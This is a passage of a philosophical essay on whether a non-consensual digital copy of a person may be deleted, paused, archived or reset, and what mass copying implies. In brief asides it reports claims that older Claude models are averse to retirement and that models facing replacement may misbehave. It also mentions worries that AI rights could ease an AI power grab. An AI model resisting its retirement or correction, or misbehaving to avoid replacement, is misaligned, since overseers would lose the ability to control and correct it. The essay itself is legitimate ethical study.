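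Her opposition is still useful as evidence, especially early on, because an unexplained difference between her and the copy may mean the company has edited or deceived it. The difference may also have an innocent cause, such as her having gone home when the copy didn't. Once the panel has found the cause and dealt with any tampering, her disagreement is no longer a reason to delay.

Ines may also be able to offer the copy something no independent host can. If it wants to die because it has lost its family and its old life, she is one of the few people who could let it back into them. She could invite it to speak at their mother's birthday, or give it half of the work they both trained for. An offer like that is much more useful than an objection. The copy should have time to try what she offers, as long as Ines means it and won't withdraw the offer once the copy has dropped its request. If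 the copy tries it and still wants to die, or understands the offer and turns it down, she has to let it die.

### If they are branches of one person

If the copy is a continuation of Ines, their agreement is one person's decision about part of their own life. The most serious objection to Ines's demand, that it would kill someone else, then no longer applies. If the copy has existed for one day, deleting it might be like choosing to forget an unpleasant evening.

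The panel would still have only one person's judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe someone who judges the same act differently on two occasions as disagreeing with themselves over time. If the two branches agree, one person has given the same answer twice. The percentages in the table don't change, because they depend on how alike the two minds are, whether or not they belong to one person. The tests for a valid request still apply. If the company has deceived a person in one branch, she hasn't made an informed decision just because her other branch knows the truth.

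If the copy is Ines, it can't be an intruder in her family, because the family is also its own. This weakens one reason for the request. If the copy wants to die because it thinks it has no right to be there, somebody should tell it that, on this view, it has as much right as she does.

When the branches disagree, one person is undecided about an irreversible step. Most people would wait until they had made up their minds, but Ines and the copy may never do so, because they grow further apart as they wait. It then makes more sense to let each branch decide about the years that only it would live. Even when they agree, their opinions shouldn't count equally after ten years apart. Ines remembers only the first forty-one years of the life she would be agreeing to end, so the panel should rely mainly on what the copy says about the last ten.

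## Pausing, archiving or resetting the copy instead

When Ines wants the copy deleted and the copy wants to live, someone at the company may suggest pausing it. A paused copy couldn't contact Ines's sister or answer questions about Ines. The engineers would keep its full state and could resume it whenever a court told them to, so pausing it wouldn't kill it.

### A pause that keeps everything

The argument that pausing is much milder than deletion comes from a dispute about safety. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, the AI entrepreneur Suleyman (2026) argues that rights would make AI systems much harder to control, and other critics fear that rights would outlaw an off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply by supposing that the law recognizes some future AI systems as persons with a fundamental right to continuity of existence. They think this right might include protection from permanent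 deletion and rights to a persistent state and a single, unified identity. A pause that preserves the system's full state infringes none of these. It restricts only the system's liberty, its right to be active in the world, and governments already restrict human liberty through quarantine, detention and psychiatric commitment.

In one way a pause is easier on the person than detention. Prisoners experience their imprisonment and lose those years of their lives, whereas a suspended system experiences nothing. Alexander and Simon compare this to dreamless sleep, except that sleepers still age. They add that digital systems usually run in clock cycles, with tiny gaps between steps, so switching one off just lengthens one of those gaps.

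They also write that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, which is too optimistic for a copy of a human. If the company paused Ines's copy for thirty years, the copy would wake up with its plans intact and find that its mother had died and its friends had retired. It would have as many years ahead of it as before but fewer reasons for wanting them. It would lose very little from a week's pause.

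A pause also needs a justification. Alexander and Simon rely on the principle of proportionality, which requires a government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a legitimate aim. They apply it to preventing catastrophic harm to humans. A short pause might pass the test if the copy was stealing from Ines and someone needed time to cut it off from her bank. Her distress at the copy's existence wouldn't justify a pause, because court orders can protect her while it keeps running.

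Alexander and Simon would let a monitoring system suspend a dangerous AI person quickly. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and the AI person could appeal. Since it might be unconscious during the hearing, it could choose an agent in advance to speak for it. Further reviews would follow at set intervals, and the government might have to justify each extension. Without these reviews, a suspension could become permanent, which they acknowledge is equivalent to deletion.

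A pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The company could extend it every year for decades, each time with a plausible excuse, and eventually lose the stored copy. A safer rule would set a date on which the copy resumes unless somebody persuades a court that it shouldn't.

### Keeping minds that nobody is running

Bostrom and Shulman want developers to preserve the most advanced current AI systems so that people could later revive them and improve their existences. They think saving a system's full state at every step would be ideal but probably too expensive. The next best option is to save each instance's full state when it ends. If that is also too expensive, they want the developer to keep everything needed to reconstruct the end state exactly, including the trained model, its training data, its random seeds and whatever users typed. They suggest a storage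 budget of perhaps 0.1 percent of what the system costs to run. If a company spent $1 million a year running Ines's copy, that would be $1,000 a year.

Reconstruction would require a computer to run the copy's whole year again, starting from the hospital file. Bostrom and Shulman themselves hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If the mind is conscious and spent that year in isolation, reconstructing it would therefore put someone through the isolation a second time. The company should instead save the copy's state at the end of the year.

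The AI developer Anthropic adopted part of this idea in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It promised to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models and the risk that models facing replacement will misbehave. It described the possible effect on the models' own welfare as its most speculative reason.

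The commitment still stood in late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of current and retired models, and the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It has already gone further for one model, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter because it had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

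Other developers may keep old weights too, but they have not necessarily promised to. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, it did not say what would happen to the weights, though it kept the models available to software developers for the time being. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's first steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

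Preserved weights are more like the hospital file than like a paused copy. Many instances of a model run from the same weights, which don't record what any one instance has been through. If the company made Ines's copy a promise like Anthropic's, it could keep the promise by storing the hospital file and still erase the copy's memories of the year it had lived. The promise would also end with the company. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might regard a file that can start a new copy of a skilled adult as its most valuable asset.

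Storage also does nothing for a mind that wants to be active. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement. She finds newer ones less averse but suspects they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. If she is right about the older models, knowing that their weights are safe may not comfort them much.

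### When the copy wants to end

Anthropic hopes to bring its retired models back. A copy that wanted to live would welcome a similar plan, but one that had asked to die might dread it.

Suppose Ines's copy makes a valid request for deletion, and the company archives it instead, arguing that it won't feel anything. If nobody restarts the copy, it will experience the same thing as if the company had deleted it. But before it stops, it has to face the possibility of being restarted. If someone restarts it, it will wake up among strangers, in an existence it refused. Keeping the saved state is a sensible precaution while the panel doubts the request. Once the panel has accepted the request, the archive mainly serves other people, such as a company that wants its product back or a historian who wants a record.

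The best argument for archiving the copy anyway is that the panel could be wrong. An engineer might later discover that the company had edited the copy, or find a cure for its despair. Some copies would want to keep that possibility open and could ask to be archived on their own terms. A copy might give the only decryption key to a friend, say what would have to change before anyone woke it, and set a date for destroying the file. But a copy that has heard this offer and still wants deletion should get it. A right to continued existence protects the copy from people who want to end its life, so it would be strange to use that right to keep the copy available against its will.

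If the copy is a continuation of Ines, she might want the archive as a way to survive her own death. But she can keep the hospital file for that purpose, so she doesn't need to preserve a branch that has asked to end.

### Time to think

Waiting periods give people who ask to die time to reconsider, and they give doctors time to investigate. Pausing a copy that asks to be deleted only gives time to investigate. If the panel pauses it on a Monday and resumes it ninety days later, it will continue the thought it was having on Monday, with no new experiences and no time to tire of its own arguments. A copy can reconsider only while it is running, but if its request is well founded, keeping it running makes it live through days it didn't want.

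A simple calculation shows how long such a wait might reasonably be. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the copy would withdraw its request if it had more time. Suppose also that a mistaken deletion would harm it by 45, the figure from the earlier example in which the copy and Ines are separate people, and that each further month of running harms it by 2. Waiting long enough to catch every change of mind avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 45, or 9, which justifies at most four and a half months of unwanted existence.

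The best wait is probably shorter, because people who change their minds may well do so early. Suppose the chance that the copy has withdrawn its request reaches 10 percent after one month, 15 after two, 18 after three and 20 after four.

| Length of wait | Chance of withdrawal by then | Expected loss avoided | Cost of running | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
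| 2 months | 15% | 6.75 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 3 months | 18% | 8.1 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 20% | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 months | 20% | 9 | 10 | −1 |

On these invented figures, a two-month wait is best. A third month would avoid an expected loss of only 1.35 while adding a loss of 2. The table slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because running no longer bothers a copy that has changed its mind. These are months as the copy experiences them, so running it faster wouldn't shorten its wait.

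The result depends heavily on both estimates. Among Canadians who asked for an assisted death and were not near the end of life, about 9 percent withdrew. At that rate the wait should last two months at most. If the copy were so distressed that each month did it 20 units of harm, even a 20 percent chance of withdrawal would justify only about two weeks. But with a kind host and some company, a further month might do it no harm, and the panel could wait much longer. That is another reason to move the copy before the waiting period begins.

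A pause is most useful while other people are preparing something. Suppose it takes six months to find an independent host. Running the copy on the company's computers during that time would do it 12 units of harm, more than the 9 that waiting could prevent. The panel could instead pause the copy until the host is ready and then let it run there for two months, which would do it no more than 4 units of harm. The copy should agree to this first. It may be glad to skip the six months, but it may also fear that nobody will get around to resuming it once it can no longer complain.

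The calculation leaves out the wrong of making a competent person go on existing against their will. It is easier to defend a short wait to find out whether the copy's wish to stop existing is settled than a longer wait imposed after the panel knows it is settled.

### Resetting the copy

Suppose the copy learns on its third day that the company scanned Ines without permission, and it objects. The company's engineers then restore a saved state from the second evening. The restored copy is friendly and cooperative, and it has no complaint because it doesn't know what happened.

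To reset the copy, engineers delete its current state and start an instance from an older one. The copy loses whatever it did and learned in between, so it loses more the further back they go. If the engineers first save the state in which the copy objects, they have paused one copy and started another, again without asking.

Resetting the copy doesn't answer its objection, because the company still did what the copy objected to. A burglar who drugs his victim so that she forgets the theft still owes her what he stole. The restored copy has the same character, so it will presumably object again if it learns the same facts. The company can prevent this only by deceiving the copy or resetting it each time it finds out. The company could then truthfully report that no copy now running has complained, so inspectors should ask for a record of every reset.

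If the company isolated the copy for a year, restoring the state from its first evening would replace it with a mind that had never been lonely. The copy that lived through the year would be no better off. But if the copy is a continuation of Ines, the same person would lose a terrible memory. She might be grateful, or she might prefer to keep the memory and sue. A copy could reasonably choose a reset after torture, but if the reset would erase years, its choice should pass the same tests as a request for deletion.

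Language models have drafted rules on resetting AI agents. *Can AI agents make law?* describes 40 simulated assemblies that researchers in Norway ran using six families of models. In each assembly, a single model played every role, including an idealist, a libertarian, a neutral secretary and, in half of them, an authoritarian. The characters proposed articles for an imaginary nation of AI agents, debated them, and voted on a draft. One of the resulting 627 clauses begins, "No agent shall be forcibly reset to a prior state", and allows exceptions only with the agent's consent or as an audited last resort. Thirteen clauses in eleven sessions dealt with returning agents to earlier states, and several gave agents a right to this.

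Termination came up far more often, in 86 clauses across 38 sessions. Only 18 of those clauses specified who could end an agent. Another 27 called for due process or a judicial process without naming anyone to carry it out. Remedies such as reinstatement or compensation appeared in only 10 sessions.

The experiment shows that language models can extend familiar ideas about bodily and mental integrity to something that can't happen to a human body. It isn't evidence that the models mind being reset, or that a copied person would. The instructions called for a bill of rights with protections for vulnerable groups and absolute prohibitions, so protective clauses were almost bound to appear. In two of the six families, even the authoritarian voted for every provision, but agreement within an assembly is weak evidence because all its members were the same model.

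The drafts are least developed on who decides and what happens if they decide wrongly, which is where Ines's copy would need the most help. Alexander and Simon's review board, appeals and designated agent would provide much of what is missing if the copy were paused. A copy facing a reset needs the agent even more, because afterwards it won't know there is anything to appeal.

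## Whether making further copies creates a duty to delete

Suppose the company hears the copy's objection, admits it was wrong to start the copy, and starts another a week later. It would have a commercial reason to do so. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so whoever has a working one can profit by selling its labor at scale. Within a few years a thousand instances may be running, and many people would conclude that somebody has to delete them.

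That conclusion could mean that the company must start no more instances, erase the saved states it starts them from, or delete the instances already running. Further copying greatly strengthens the case for stopping and for erasing the saved states, but it adds almost nothing to the case for deleting a running instance that hasn't asked to be deleted.

The duty to stop is clear, since starting a second instance repeats the wrong of starting the first. Each new instance also strengthens the duty to erase the file, because it is further evidence of what the company will do with it. A court might accept a promise not to run the file again and a lock on the server after one instance, but it would be foolish to accept them after a thousand. Erasing a file ends no life, and the duty to erase has only narrow exceptions. Ines may want the hospital file kept, a court may need a sealed version as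 evidence for a while, and a state saved from a running instance is that instance's own backup, which it may keep or destroy.

Deleting a running instance harms the instance. A company may deserve a harsher penalty for its thousandth offense than for its first, but the thousandth instance did nothing wrong. Deleting it would prevent further offenses only if the company was making new copies from that instance's state, and a court could stop that by moving the instance out of the company's reach. Similarly, if the fertility clinic in the earlier example had used fifty women's eggs without asking, that would be an overwhelming reason to close the clinic and take away its freezers, but no reason to harm the fifty children.

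### A refusal the copy remembers

When the company started the first instance, it could say that there was no copy to ask, but it can't say that about the second. Suppose it saves the copy's state on the third day, just after the copy has objected, and starts a new instance from that state. The new instance remembers refusing and, from its point of view, finds a moment later that the company has gone ahead. People can disagree about whether it is the same person as the first copy, but the company knew what this mind thought about being started before starting the new instance.

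A company that wanted to avoid this could go back to the hospital file, which contains no objection because Ines was unconscious during the scan. Instances started from it would object only when they learned the truth. But Ines has now refused on her own behalf, and a copy with her character objected within three days. The company would be like a surgeon who waits until a patient is under anesthetic to give her blood, knowing that she refuses it whenever she is awake.

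A new instance inherits an objection only to being created. It has more to complain about than the first copy did, but it may still want to live. If the saved copy had asked for deletion, the company has knowingly started someone who wanted not to exist, which is a very clear case of wrongful creation. Even then, someone should ask the new instance what it wants, because it can withdraw a request it remembers making.

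### A right to leave for good

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest the right to leave permanently and the ban on reloading copies that objected as protections that make sense for digital people but not for humans. They don't work out the details. They also warn against granting digital people as many rights as possible, since some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take power.

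A copy could leave certain conditions without ceasing to exist. It might use the right to leave the company and move to an independent host. It would still need the ban on further copies, because otherwise the company could let it go and immediately start another in the same isolation.

As worded, the ban protects only copies that objected, so it doesn't cover the hospital file, which was saved before anyone had objected. If the copy leaves in March, the company could start an instance from the hospital file in April without reloading any copy that had refused. MacAskill and Moorhouse separately suggest banning attempts to simulate a living person without consent, which would cover the file while Ines is alive but not after she dies. A better rule would apply a copy's objection to every earlier saved state of the same mind, whoever holds it, with an exception only for Ines, who may have her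 own plans for the hospital file. This wider rule would deprive no copy of anything, because a state that nobody has started contains no one who could miss out.

### A thousand instances

Suppose the company has started 1,000 instances over three years, all from the state it saved on the third day. It put 970 to work alone sorting documents, and all 970 ask to be deleted. It rented the other 30 to a language school, where they teach and argue with their students, and have made friends. These 30 still object to having been made, but they don't want to die. An appalled judge considers ordering the company to delete all 1,000.

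An order to delete all 1,000 copies would kill 30 people who hadn't agreed to it. The consent of the other 970 doesn't change this, because each person can consent only to their own death. If 970 of a hospital's 1,000 patients asked for an assisted death, the doctors couldn't also kill the other 30. The 30 copies can't veto the deletion of the 970 either. The same holds if all of them are continuations of Ines, since each branch still decides only for itself.

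Deciding by majority would also be easy to abuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that splits into a million people on November 1, who all vote on November 2 and merge back into one on November 3. If a majority of instances could decide who lived, the company could delete thirty inconvenient witnesses by starting a few thousand more instances from a state in which the mind wants to be deleted.

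*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* leaves open how to add up the interests of thousands of nearly identical instances. In *New book in draft! Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel goes further and expects our understanding of how to treat people to fail catastrophically when applied to "persons" who can divide, merge, overlap and back themselves up. He may well be right about elections and welfare payments, but deletion is easier because it doesn't require adding up interests. Each request is about one instance's own existence, so we can apply the familiar rule that one person can't consent to another's death.

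Asking the copies about deletion requires knowing how many people there are. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists parallel instances, merged or erased memories and dormant copies among the things that make digital minds hard to count. If the company ran two instances in lockstep with identical inputs, it would be reasonable to argue about whether they were one person or two, but both would give the same answer, so the argument wouldn't affect what to do. Once their experiences differ, somebody has to ask each of them.

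The company might offer to question a random sample instead. If it asked 50 of the 1,000, there would be about a 21 percent chance that all 50 wanted deletion and the company missed the 30 who did not. With a sample of 100, the chance would still be about 4 percent. Interviewing all 1,000 for two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or a working week for fifty interviewers.

All 1,000 copies began with the same mind, memories and objection. If the company assigned them to the two jobs more or less at random and edited none of them, the 30 and the 970 almost certainly want different things because they have lived differently. This suggests that many of the 970 want to get away from the document sorting more than they want to stop existing. As with a single copy, they should first have the chance to live as the 30 do, and those who still ask for deletion should get it.

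Some of the 970 may fear that the company will use the 30 to make more copies, since anyone who controls a running instance can save its state and start another. They might ask for the 30 to be deleted as well, so that nobody can ever start this mind again. Only deletion would guarantee this completely, but they aren't entitled to a guarantee that requires deleting the 30. They can reasonably demand that the company lose all access to the 30, and that the new host get a legislature to make it a crime to copy the 30 without their permission.

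### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia entry from the future. The title alludes to a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades to test image software without her permission. In 2031 a graduate student, Miguel Acevedo, agrees to a brain scan, which becomes the first good enough to run. Over the next eighteen years, researchers duplicate it more than eighty times, always with permission from him or from an organization he sets up to manage the rights. In 2049 it emerges that people are sharing and running the scan without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how others use it, and it becomes the most widely copied brain in the world. Near the end of his life he calls the upload his greatest mistake and wants to delete every copy.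 By the time of the entry he is dead, and between 6.5 and 10 million instances are running at any moment.

Acevedo's early consent did him little good later. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), which is about AI re-creations of the dead, finds the same problem with imitations that already exist. Michael Bommer authorized an AI representation of himself, but how it would operate after his death depended on his spouse, the company providing it and models that could change. The paper also mentions a proposed enforceable "do not bot me" clause, which would let people refuse re-creation in advance. Such a clause might have helped Acevedo's heirs if courts were willing to enforce it.

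His wish to delete every copy covers both files and people. He is right about the files, although nobody could delete them all, because one is on a space probe that has left the solar system. When a file has spread that far, a ban on running it has to achieve most of what erasing it would have achieved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's ban wouldn't be enough for Acevedo. He was looking forward to the experiments when the researchers scanned him, so every instance starts out cheerful and the file contains no objection. The people running it tell each new instance that the year is 2033 to keep it cooperative.

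The story also shows why a ban has to distinguish a wish to stop from a refusal to be restarted. The first instance is in great discomfort because of a fault in its simulated sense of touch, and the researchers shut it down at its request after about seven minutes. Once they have built it a comfortable environment, it meets the original Acevedo and appears with him at a press conference. Its request was a complaint about the fault, and the researchers would have been wrong to treat it as a decision never to run again.

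The entry lists the working hours and typical mental illnesses of the millions of running instances, but not whether any of them wants to go on. Acevedo can't answer for them. Some readers will feel that he doesn't need to, because a life of unrelieved misery ought to end whether or not anybody asks. That argument is strong here, and it resembles the defense that Bradley and Saad thought most promising for Emma's makers. But most of the misery in the story comes from the work. Anyone who can delete ten million instances can also stop the work, and pausing the instances would end their suffering as fast as deleting them.

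Somebody could then resume the paused instances in batches, in decent conditions, and ask whether they want to live. If 3 percent of ten million did, as in the smaller case, a blanket deletion would kill 300,000 people. If interviewers mistook one in a hundred of those for someone who wanted deletion, 3,000 would still die. A second interview would reduce that to 30 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, which they might not be. One round of two-hour interviews would keep 10,000 people busy for a year. A large country hires far more people than that for a census, and the paused instances wouldn't notice the wait.

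The misery argument is strongest when a rescuer can't pause the copies or talk to them, and has only a switch that deletes them all. If nearly all of them were in agony and no other help was coming, the rescuer could defend using the switch, but would still be killing some people who would have said no.

### Deleting copies on request

A company might accept all this and adopt a policy that seems considerate. It starts as many instances of Ines as it likes and deletes any instance within a minute of its request.

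In "Lena," instances doing menial work lose their motivation after 200 to 300 hours and rebel about a hundred hours later. Suppose Ines's copies each work for 300 hours before asking for deletion. At $20 an hour, a thousand of them would do $6 million worth of work. If deleting them settled what the company owed them, it would keep the $6 million and could then start another thousand. It would know in advance that copying someone without consent would cost it almost nothing. That is an even better deal than the one the judges refused to allow in the Chorzów case. At a minimum, the company should have to give up everything it earned, however promptly it deleted the copies.

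The policy would also affect which minds the company chose to run. It would soon notice that instances from some saved states asked later than others, and it would start using those. After enough rounds it might have a version of Ines that never asked, or that asked just as the work was finished. Emma's makers develop something similar, a protocol for generating copies of her that exist only long enough to solve one part of a problem and report the answer. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried about the temptation to make human-grade AI with a built-in desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humanlike*, argues that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should have both the capacity and the inclination to rebel if mistreated. On that view, a copy that refuses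 to sort more documents after 300 hours is better off than one that never minds.

The policy has some merit, since a copier who deletes on request treats its copies better than one who keeps them running against their will. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that some digital minds may not care about being switched off, especially if it is painless. Copies of Ines would care, because they would have her fear of death. Offering them deletion is a decent way to treat someone who already exists and has decided to be deleted, but it can't give the company permission to start another copy.

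### What a copy owes its maker

The company may answer more bluntly that it made these instances and can therefore end them. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine someone who builds a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000 and keeps it running for $10 a month. After a couple of years, the owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and the owner replies that it owes them its life and should be grateful for the time it has had.

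In the best version of the argument, the robot's life can't be separated from its ending. A rancher raises a steer on pleasant hills and kills it for meat. The steer had a good life overall and wouldn't have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to kill it, so perhaps it has nothing to resent. Similarly, the owner wouldn't have built the robot if that had meant paying $10 a month forever.

Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure how well this objection works for steers, and they reject it for beings with humanlike minds. In their counterexample, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. Ana and Vijay point out that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.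 Schwitzgebel and Garza grant that the child in some sense owes his parents his existence, but say "that is not a callable debt." According to Alexander and Simon, Schwitzgebel rejects the objection again in *Humanlike*.

The company's version of the argument is weaker than Ana and Vijay's because they at least made their son from their own cells, while the company used a scan it had no right to have. The appeal of a package deal also depends on the maker being free to offer the package or not. The company wasn't free to offer it, so it can't rely on the terms. And if a mind's debt to its maker for existing did entitle the maker to end it, the company could gain power over a thousand lives by committing the same wrong a thousand times.

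Schwitzgebel and Garza think instead that whoever deliberately brings such a being into existence becomes responsible for its welfare and owes it more than they would owe a human stranger. They compare the maker to a parent, an employer or a god, depending on how much control the maker has. None of these fits Ines's copies exactly, because they are adults from the start and don't need raising, but they do need somebody's hardware to run. Schwitzgebel and Garza also say the maker should support the being or at least send it out with "a fair shot of leading a satisfactory existence," which suits the copies better. The company takes on that duty to another person each time it starts an instance.

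These obligations could cost more than anyone can pay. If running one instance costs $1 million a year, running a thousand costs $1 billion, and the company may go bankrupt. Alexander and Simon mention that a right to continued existence might include access to energy, as human rights include food and water, though they don't necessarily endorse that. Children don't lose their claim to live when a parent goes bankrupt, and digital people can be cheaper to rescue. If the cost depends mainly on computing use, a new host could run all thousand at a tenth of human speed for about $100 million a year. They would struggle to hold a conversation with anyone outside, but they could still talk to one another.
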